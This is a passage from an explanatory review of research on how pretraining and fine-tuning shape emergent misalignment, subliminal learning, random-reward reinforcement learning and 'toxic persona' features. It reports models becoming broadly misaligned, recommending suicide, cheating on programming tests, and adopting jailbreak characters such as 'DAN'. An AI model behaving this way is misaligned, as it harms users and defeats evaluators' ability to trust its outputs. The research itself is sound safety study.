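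Knowledge from earlier training can produce the opposite of what the fine-tuning examples teach. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told this model that the year was 1984, it adopted malevolent goals. The first *Terminator* film, in which the same actor plays a malevolent robot, is set in 1984. Neither the year nor the malevolent goals appeared in the fine-tuning data.

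However, pretraining alone does not determine the outcome. In a further experiment, the model learned to act as a particular US president whenever a string of digits contained that president's number. The researchers then tested it on presidents left out of the training. It succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others, even though the pretraining was identical.

Betley and colleagues explain these results after the fact and offer no general theory of what fine-tuning on a given dataset will do. Their explanation would be more convincing if it could predict new cases, but one attempt at this failed. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name either teams from coastal US states (98 examples) or teams from the American South (99 examples) as its favourites. Because Americans associate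 these regions with different politics, Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern model more conservative, and chose nine political questions in advance.

The models' political answers changed, but not in the predicted way. Each question asked for a rating from 0 to 9, and the original model put at least 95 per cent probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The two fine-tuned models spread their answers much more widely and usually answered similarly. Both supported gun rights, usually a conservative position, more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion. When Terry asked the fine-tuned models to explain their most unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense.

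Terry suggests that the models may have become less coherent, or may have learned to express opinions where the original would usually say it had none. Neither explanation requires an association between sport and politics. Training a third model on opinions with no regional meaning, such as favourite colours, would help to separate these possibilities. The experiment used one model and one training recipe, so it doesn't refute the pretraining explanation, but it shows that a plausible association can fail to have the expected effect.

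### Why models learn the broad behaviour

Even if pretraining links old bird names to the nineteenth century, a model could learn a narrower lesson, which is to speak like a nineteenth-century person only about birds. Betley and colleagues compare the two lessons in Bayesian terms. Someone who always speaks from the nineteenth century is far more likely than a modern assistant to give the answers in the training data. But someone who does so only when the subject is birds is exactly as likely to give them. The probabilities of the data therefore cancel, leaving

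P(broad | data) / P(narrow | data) = P(broad) / P(narrow)

Which of the two lessons the model learns depends entirely on its prior, meaning how readily it would adopt each one before seeing the fine-tuning data.

Betley and colleagues speculate that two things influence this prior. The first is a direct effect of the pretraining data, which cont

ain many texts by nineteenth-century speakers and none by people who become Victorian only when asked to name a bird, so the model should devote more of its representational capacity to the former. The second is complexity, in the sense that the narrow lesson may need larger changes to the weights.

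Models trained on bad advice provide some evidence about complexity. Turner and colleagues (2025) found that models misaligned only on medical questions needed larger weights than broadly misaligned ones to fit the same training data equally well. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they found that the broad solution was much easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability.

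The linear model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Let one feature have size 1 in every chat prompt, and let a second have size 1/2 in questions about birds and 0 elsewhere. Fine-tuning has to raise the score for a nineteenth-century answer to a bird question by 1, so the changes in the two weights must satisfy

Δw₁ + Δw₂/2 = 1

The purely broad solution, (1, 0), has length 1, and the purely narrow solution, (0, 2), has length 2 because the feature for birds is weaker. The smallest change that fits is (0.8, 0.4), which raises the score for a nineteenth-century answer by 0.8 on every other question. If the feature for birds had size 2 instead, the smallest change would be (0.2, 0.4), and it would raise that score by only 0.2.

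The broad solution should therefore be easier if the model represents what its prompts have in common more strongly than what sets the training prompts apart. Pretraining could cause that difference in strength, but so could instruction training or the chat format. Soligo and colleagues' result explains why behaviour spreads but doesn't show where the relevant features came from.

Ordinary changes to the training recipe do not seem to produce the narrow solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* varied the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better and also gave better-aligned answers to other questions. With 200 or more test questions, the alignment advantage in these pairs was at most about 5 points out of 100.

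### One direction or several

If different bad datasets amplify the same representation from pretraining, models trained on them should change internally in similar ways. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They extracted a direction from each misaligned model by comparing average activity. Li and colleagues report that the directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another.

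Haseeb and Tahir looked for attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, that contribute to the shared misalignment direction in all three of their advice-trained models. For each model, they copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activity towards that direction. Of 368 candidate heads, the same three ranked in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the expected number of heads in common would be 5³/368², or less than 0.001.

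They then did the reverse, replacing the output of each misaligned model's top five heads with the original model's output. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent after medical training, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent after financial training and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent after sports training. Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers instead gave average shares of 33.5, 55.3 and 42.6 per cent, respectively. The answers did not become less coherent. These figures come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but they show that the behaviour partly depends on the shared heads.

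However, all three models were fine-tuned from the same starting model, and all were trained on advice. Heads that change readily under any training on advice would also appear in all three lists. The similarity may therefore be due as much to the kind of text as to misalignment.

Li and colleagues tested this by including datasets in other formats. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction from a harmless conversational dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. When they rewrote the medical advice as functions to complete, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original medical direction. The direction from the unpopular tastes in code form had a similarity of −0.12 with the original medical direction.

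They also tested the effect of removing one model's misalignment direction from another model. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction found in an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent. If all datasets shared a single misalignment direction, both removals should have reduced the rate, so the similarity between advice datasets is weak evidence of a common origin.

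### Where the harm appears

Li and colleagues found that harm decreases with distance from the training prompts, which is the most detailed evidence that the spread follows the starting model's representations. Their main test used 822 prompts from a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They kept only prompts to which a smaller model gave a harmful answer when told to be evil, which removed questions that leave little room for harm. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and correlated each group's distance with its average harm score.

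Grouping makes the correlation look stronger than it is for individual prompts. Suppose that distance accounts for a small part of the harm on a single prompt and that the rest is independent noise. Averaging 20 prompts reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of 20 and barely affects the trend. Ignoring the sign, a correlation of r between single prompts then becomes about

√(r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/20))

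With r = 0.23, this gives 0.73, the size of the average correlation that Li and colleagues report. Such a result would show a clear trend across groups of prompts, but distance would still poorly predict the answer to any single prompt. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, which raises the figure further, although the trend appears in many layers.

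Distance may partly be a proxy for how much freedom a prompt allows. A request for a poem gives a model more opportunity to produce harmful content than a request to translate a sentence. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data, so freedom could explain some of the correlation. Li and colleagues found no such strong relationship for insecure code, so the trend there needs another explanation.

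They found a measure that works better for small changes in wording. They fitted a direction in the starting model's activity to the fine-tuned model's harm scores, then used it to predict how paraphrases and added random tokens would change the harm. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.75. Fitting the direction requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so the method doesn't predict the outcome in advance, but it does show that the starting model's activity contains relevant information.

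Most of the starting models had already been instruction-trained, so linking these results to pretraining requires a comparison with base models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* makes this comparison for two Qwen models. It measured how strongly each test prompt's activations pointed along 150 randomly chosen activation vectors, then used these measurements to predict how harmless the answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. On held-out prompts, the measurements explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in harmlessness for both base and instruction-trained models. Some of the relevant information is therefore present before instruction training.

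That information may be quite simple, however, such as whether a prompt is about medicine or asks for an opinion. The base models' answers predicted the misaligned models' behaviour less well. On the two larger sets of questions, the average harmlessness scores of the base and misaligned models had a correlation of about 0.3, which corresponds to about 9 per cent of the variation. The correlation should be much higher if narrow fine-tuning simply brought back the base model's behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because base models do not follow instructions well and needed the prompts in a different format.

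### Chat format and overfitting

*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026) proposes instead that fine-tuning attaches the new behaviour to the tokens of the chat template. Chat models receive every message between the same special tokens, which mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Behaviour attached to those tokens would therefore appear in every conversation, whatever the subject. In the linear example, the tokens would be the feature that all prompts share. Pretraining would also play a smaller role, because a model learns what these tokens mean mainly in instruction training.

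Some measurements fit this explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared how fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on training prompts and on test prompts. At the last token of the prompt, in a middle layer, the overlap between a test prompt's activations and those of the training prompts before fine-tuning explained about 84 per cent of the variation in how similar their shifts were. When activations were averaged over the whole prompt, the overlap explained only about 25 per cent. A chat template would be expected to matter most at the end of the prompt, but that is also where any model gathers the information it needs to begin an answer.

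Shared tokens can't fully explain the harm, because it varies with the prompt even when the template stays the same. Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on text that has no chat template. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their starting models on random web text, averaging the difference over 10,000 texts at each of the first five tokens. When they added this average difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

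An AI agent that could see these differences correctly identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be a poor guide to the effects of broader training.

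The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same topic, a model can reduce its training error by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they took models trained on documents about false facts and replaced the activity along the trace with the starting model's activity. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, while two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text. When the researchers mixed web text of the kind used in pretraining into the fine-tuning data, the traces became much weaker, even with only one web text for every ten documents. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Mixing sometimes made the models learn the false facts less well.

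These mixing experiments did not use misaligned models, but the linear example suggests how mixing would affect misalignment. If the training data also contains ordinary questions with ordinary answers, the weight on the shared feature has to stay at zero, so only the narrow solution fits. Misalignment should then disappear from ordinary questions but remain wherever the narrower feature is present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this pattern after mixing insecure code with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned on the standard questions at every proportion of insecure code, but with a system prompt about coding it gave misaligned answers to the same questions, and more of them as the proportion increased.

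A small amount of ordinary data in the fine-tuning set can therefore change how far the behaviour spreads, even when the pretraining is the same. Representations from pretraining may still determine what the misaligned answers contain, but how far the behaviour spreads depends partly on whether the fine-tuning data lacks contrasting examples.

Even the length of the training answers can affect whether a model becomes misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. The change looked lasting, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

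### Evidence about origin

Fine-tuning experiments can show that a behaviour depends on knowledge the model had before fine-tuning. The experiments with bird names and the *Terminator* films are the clearest cases, because the models used specific facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. Pretraining is by far the most likely source of these facts, since it covers much more text about history and films than instruction training does. The case for pretraining is weaker for malicious advice, because instruction training also covers harmful behaviour at length to teach the model to avoid it. A model's representation of harm could therefore come from either stage.

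The source of the facts does not explain why they appear together. The pretraining-origin hypothesis attributes this to traits occurring together in pretraining text. If so, changing that text should change how far the effects of fine-tuning spread. Researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary data and an otherwise identical model on data in which many modern speakers, such as historians of ornithology, use the old bird names. After fine-tuning on those names, the second model should be much less likely than the first to cite the telegraph as a recent invention. If both models changed equally, the association between the names and the period would not explain the effect.

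The answer may also depend on the behaviour. In its small synthetic test, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reported an effect of pretraining data for a hard task. For an easy task, varying the share of the misaligned variant in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 per cent made little difference. Pretraining may matter only for behaviour that a short fine-tuning could not teach the model from scratch.

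## How results depend on the model that training starts from

The experiments so far mostly vary the fine-tuning data and keep the model fixed. The reverse design gives different starting models the same fine-tuning and compares how their behaviour changes outside the fine-tuning domain. If the results differ, the fine-tuning data alone cannot explain them. But starting models can differ in architecture, random initial weights, pretraining data and instruction training, and only a difference caused by the pretraining data would support the claim that the behaviour comes from pretraining representations. Equal results are also hard to interpret, because most language models learn from much the same web text and may form the same representations from it.

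### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, an effect that depends on the starting model, and they published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. A teacher model with some trait, such as a strong preference for cats, generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes acquires the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original procedure. They told the teacher in a system prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and separators, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of them without the system prompt. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

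Harmful traits can also spread this way. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the *Nature* paper, students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1. This suggests that the numbers did not contain an ordinary coded message about cats or malice, because a different model of similar ability should have been able to learn that too.

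Cloud and colleagues explain this dependence with a theorem, which follows from the gradient calculation used earlier for fine-tuning. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in weights, Δ_T. Its output on a number prompt x then shifts by about g(x)·Δ_T, where g(x) is the gradient. The student trains to reproduce these shifts, so its first step, Δ_S, adds up the gradients g(x), each multiplied by the shift on that prompt and by the learning rate η. Therefore

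Δ_S·Δ_T = η Σ (g(x)·Δ_T)² ≥ 0

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait from a small gradient descent step on some task, the student's step also reduces the error on that task or leaves it unchanged. The squares appear only because both models have the same gradients, and with different starting weights the product can be positive or negative.

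For example, a teacher and a student might both start from a model with two weights, in which the gradient for liking cats is (1,1) and the gradient for a number output is (1,0). The smallest change that raises the teacher's liking for cats by 1 is (1/2, 1/2), which also shifts the number output by 1/2. The smallest change that lets the student match this shift is (1/2, 0), which raises its liking for cats by 1/2. If another student had the same gradient for the number output but a gradient of (−1,1) for liking cats, training it on the same numbers would make it like cats less.

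Subliminal learning can occur without pretraining. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in a small image classifier, where starting from the same random weights as the teacher was enough for the student to pick up the teacher's ability from outputs unrelated to that ability. A result can therefore depend heavily on the starting weights without depending on the content of the pretraining data. Two language models pretrained on identical text from different random weights might be unable to pass traits to each other.

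The theorem covers small changes to the teacher's weights, so it does not apply when the teacher was only given a system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. It also does not predict the size of the effect, which depends on the fine-tuning method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. A Qwen student picked up a preference for cats most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles most strongly at rank 64, but it picked up neither when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks the student can match the teacher's numbers only by also picking up the teacher's preference.

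The effect also depended on the prompt. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test used the training system prompt, and in 12.9 per cent when the test used no system prompt. For cats and eagles, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else recovered very little. The new preference was tied to a token that appeared in every training example, which is similar to the chat-template explanation of emergent misalignment.

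Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1 even when the teacher and student were the same model, so shared weights are not sufficient either. It is unclear whether LoRA also explains the GPT-4.1 results, because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method. Nature Asia reports that the original researchers consider the mechanism unknown and the traits they tested simplistic.

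### Random rewards

In some cases of reinforcement learning, the starting model matters and pretraining content is a more plausible reason. When reinforcement learning is used for mathematics, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model should learn nothing if the rewards are random.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found large gains in some models even when rewards were random or given for wrong answers. Before training with rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Its score rose by 29.1 percentage points when the researchers rewarded correct answers, by 24.1 when they rewarded particular wrong answers, and by 21.4 when they gave rewards at random. The two OLMo 2 models they tested improved significantly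 only when correct answers were rewarded. Llama models generally gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to habits learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without code. After training with random rewards, the share with code reached 95.6 per cent.

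To test whether the code itself helped, the researchers made models start their answers with a sentence saying they would use Python. With no further training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Rewarding answers that put the result in a box had previously improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it stopped improving when the researchers rewarded only boxed answers that contained no Python. However, when they rewarded wrong answers under the same ban, the MATH-500 gain was as large as without it, so writing code cannot be the only habit involved.

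They also propose an explanation of how random rewards could strengthen a habit. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same problem, so random rewards push the probability of answers up and down equally often. But GRPO limits how far each update can change a token's probability. Once the probability has risen by more than, say, 20 per cent, the algorithm ignores further upward pushes but accepts downward ones. After a fall of more than 20 per cent, it does the opposite. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. A 20 per cent rise would take it to 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit can only block downward pushes. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely.

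Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the limit in three ways. The runs without it did not reproduce the steady gain, and their results varied randomly from seed to seed. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, they make this bias their main explanation.

The experiments give good evidence that the coding habit existed before the reinforcement learning and that part of the gain depended on it. The evidence for where the habit came from is weaker. Shao and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data, but they conjecture that it contained many mathematical solutions with code, because the model does well when they change the numbers in a familiar problem but stops using code when they retell the problem as a different story.

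### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had memorised many of the test problems. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems. On a set of problems released after the Qwen models, it completed none exactly and answered only 2 per cent correctly.

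Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and repeated the reinforcement learning. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most slight gains, which faded as the problems became longer. They conclude that random rewards help Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. However, the comparison is slightly confounded, because the correct reward used a continuous scale while the random reward was all or nothing.

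Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much better without the official chat template, so some of the apparent learning was adaptation to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several papers on reinforcement learning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

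Leakage changes what the experiment shows about pretraining, but pretraining remains part of the explanation, since the model also learned memorised solutions before the reinforcement learning. Exact completion is better evidence of origin than a coding habit, because a model is very unlikely to produce the second half of a problem word for word unless its training data contained it. But retrieving a stored answer is not the kind of out-of-domain behaviour that the pretraining-origin hypothesis is meant to explain.

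Leakage does not seem to explain every gain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also benefited from random or wrong rewards on two kinds of task and almost never used code on either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes, as a third explanation, that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists all three explanations and leaves the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and limits on the updates.

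### One model at different stages of pretraining

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed many of the differences between models by comparing one model with earlier versions of itself. They used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released its weights at many points during pretraining. The first stage of pretraining covered about 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. The second, called mid-training, was shorter and used selected material more focused on particular tasks. Mao and colleagues gave each version 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems.

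After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards made much difference. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5 per cent, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. After a further 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised the score by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5 per cent. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation because the problems were new.

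Those 5 billion tokens are about 0.13 per cent of what the model had already trained on, so the quantity of training can hardly explain the change. The new kind of data is a more likely cause, though developers may also change other settings, such as the learning rate, between stages.

However, the effect was unstable, and only four of the eight runs at that point reached high scores. Across the 12 versions tested during mid-training, the average change with random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. If mid-training had simply given the model an ability that random rewards could bring out, the gains should have persisted. The instability may help explain why Shao and colleagues found no such gain in the finished OLMo model.

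Mao and colleagues also checked whether the later version improved only because it wrote better answers for the random rewards to reinforce. They recorded answers from a version at the end of the first stage and a version from early in mid-training, and assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both versions on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination. On the earlier version's answers, the later version gained an average of 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. On the later version's answers, they gained 13.7 and 2.9 points respectively. Better answers therefore cannot be the full explanation, because the two versions responded differently to identical training.

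In another of their tests, which is closer to out-of-domain behaviour, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The accuracy of a mid-training version on real problems still rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The reinforcement learning included no real problems and no information about correct answers, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve real problems. However, 68.5 per cent is the best of 32 runs rather than a typical result, and identifying the best run requires the correct answers.

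### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

These results belong to a wider dispute about reinforcement learning with correct rewards. On one view, it mostly makes a model use abilities that it already has more reliably. On the other, it can teach the model to solve problems that were previously beyond it. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

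1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the original model solves each one in 5 per cent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of its attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 45 per cent. But the original model overtakes the trained one at 14 attempts per problem. At 64 attempts, the original model's expected score is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent, while the trained model's cannot exceed 50 per cent. Training has made the model more reliable but has also narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

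In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. For a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, the original led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during reinforcement learning, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

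A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck if it has enough attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level word problems that it solved in less than 5 per cent of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

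Their results are limited as evidence about pretraining for two reasons. Wu and colleagues found signs that several of the mathematics tests, including MATH-500, had leaked into Qwen's training data, so some of the original models' success over many attempts may come from memory. This is less of a concern for the programming tests, which included recent problems and gave similar results. But the starting models in those tests had already had instruction training or learned from another model's solutions, so the abilities they had before reinforcement learning may not have come from pretraining.

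Some later training does more than bring out abilities the model already had. Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised its score at every number of attempts per problem they tested. Their conclusion about the limits of reinforcement learning therefore does not apply to fine-tuning in general.

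In the arithmetic experiments by Wu and colleagues, the model trained with correct rewards received a higher reward for single answers than the original model did for the best of 16. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning can add a new ability, but the trained model may only have become more reliable on problems the original model could already solve occasionally. If the original model had a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt, it would solve about 56 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts. A trained model would beat that if it solved more than 56 per cent of the same problems on the first attempt. Greater reliability could also explain the large gains that Mao and colleagues found with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues leave the effect of random-reward training on pass@k to future work.

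Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model beyond its starting point. If the original model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets eight attempts each time the problem comes up, as in their experiments, its chance of earning a reward is about 0.08 per cent each time. If practice on easier problems first raised the success rate to 1 per cent, that chance would become 7.7 per cent, and the model could start to learn from the hard problem itself. This is the rationale for a curriculum that moves from easier to harder problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, arguing that such training can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of the base model.

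The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. That year's conference version of *Spurious Rewards* described gains from random rewards as the amplification of existing behaviour, and recommended random rewards as a control in other experiments. It didn't claim that correct rewards can only amplify existing behaviour. The two sides can also disagree over definitions. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so whether an ability counts as new depends partly on how many attempts the original model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution after enough attempts. Another way to approach the question is to look for directions related to reasoning inside base models.

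### Too many differences at once

Qwen, Llama and OLMo models differ in architecture, tokenizer, pretraining data, length of training and initial weights. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, they also started with very different scores on MATH-500, such as 9.0 per cent for OLMo-2-7B and 49.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The later training also differed slightly, since Qwen2.5-Math received its official system prompt and the other models received none. This matters because meaningless placeholder text alone raised Qwen2.5-Math's score considerably. Any of these factors, or several together, could explain a difference between two model families. The same problem affects comparisons of how readily different models become misaligned after training on insecure code.

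Comparisons within a model family are more informative. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are similar in size and come from the same developer, but only the second is specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate when its answers included code, whereas Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate (39.9 per cent with code, 61.5 without). Reinforcement learning accordingly made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more often and Qwen2.5-7B use it less often. Pretraining on mathematics is a likely reason for the difference, but this comparison does not show which texts were responsible, or whether their content mattered more than the extra training.

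Successive versions of OLMo allow a tighter comparison because they share an architecture, initial weights and most of their pretraining. They still differ in more than the content of the data, since each later version has trained for longer and mid-training can change the training settings as well as the text. Twin models with controlled pretraining data avoid this problem.

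## Representations found inside models, and the text they may come from

Comparing starting models can show that something in them affects later training, but not what it is. Researchers can look for it directly by recording a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and testing whether the changes affect its behaviour. Some then search web text for passages that produce the same activity, to learn where the representation may have come from.

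### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues made this comparison, called model diffing, with their sparse autoencoder. The activity h at each token is a long list of numbers, which the autoencoder approximates as a sum:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's activity at that token. At most 64 of the 2.1 million features can have nonzero activity at any one token.

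The researchers ran GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers. They averaged each feature's activity over the tokens outside the system prompt and subtracted the earlier average from the later one. Then they ranked the features by how much their activity increased across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.

A feature can become more active without affecting the answers, so the researchers used steering to test each feature's effect. They added a multiple of its direction d to the original model's activity at every token and scored the answers. Adding too much of almost any direction makes a model write nonsense, so they used the largest multiple that left at most 10 per cent of the answers incoherent. They also subtracted the same directions from the activity of the misaligned models. Ten features had the strongest effects in both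 tests.

Adding a feature's direction to a normal model shows that the feature can cause misalignment. Subtracting it from a misaligned model shows whether the misalignment caused by fine-tuning depends on that feature. The researchers worked out what the ten features represent only after selecting them, by reading the texts that activated them most, so they did not choose the features for sounding evil.

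### The toxic persona

The feature for morally dubious characters, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", has the strongest effect, though it ranked tenth by increase in activity. In one of the web passages that activate it most, captured German servicemen joke about firing on mansions. In chat transcripts, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. When the researchers added the feature's direction, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character.

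Most of the other nine features involve sarcasm or fiction, and their effects differ. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas a satire feature caused factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. No fine-tuned model's misbehaviour quite matched the effect of any single feature. Fine-tuning therefore seems to amplify a mixture of features rather than just one.

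The toxic persona can also become more active without any visible misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, and it also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. The misalignment score was zero in both cases. The researchers see such a rise as a possible early warning of misalignment.

The version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time before any fine-tuning on bad data. About half of those answers recommended suicide to people with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning the model on harmless human-written data raised the rate to as much as three times that level, but only in the areas where it already misbehaved. Fine-tuning it on bad advice made it misbehave across the whole range of prompts, much like the safety-trained version. A general weakening of earlier training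 might explain the narrow increase from harmless data, but it does not explain the broad misbehaviour from bad advice.

Safety training did matter when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning. They trained two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, one with safety training and one without, by rewarding bad answers. Both became misaligned, but the version without safety training became substantially more so. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

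They also suggest that training on a reward may draw on a representation the model already has, because a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer. The models' written reasoning fits this suggestion, since some misaligned models mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak. A reward for wrong answers contains no such names, so the models must have learned them earlier, though not necessarily in pretraining.

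### A direction that gains a new use

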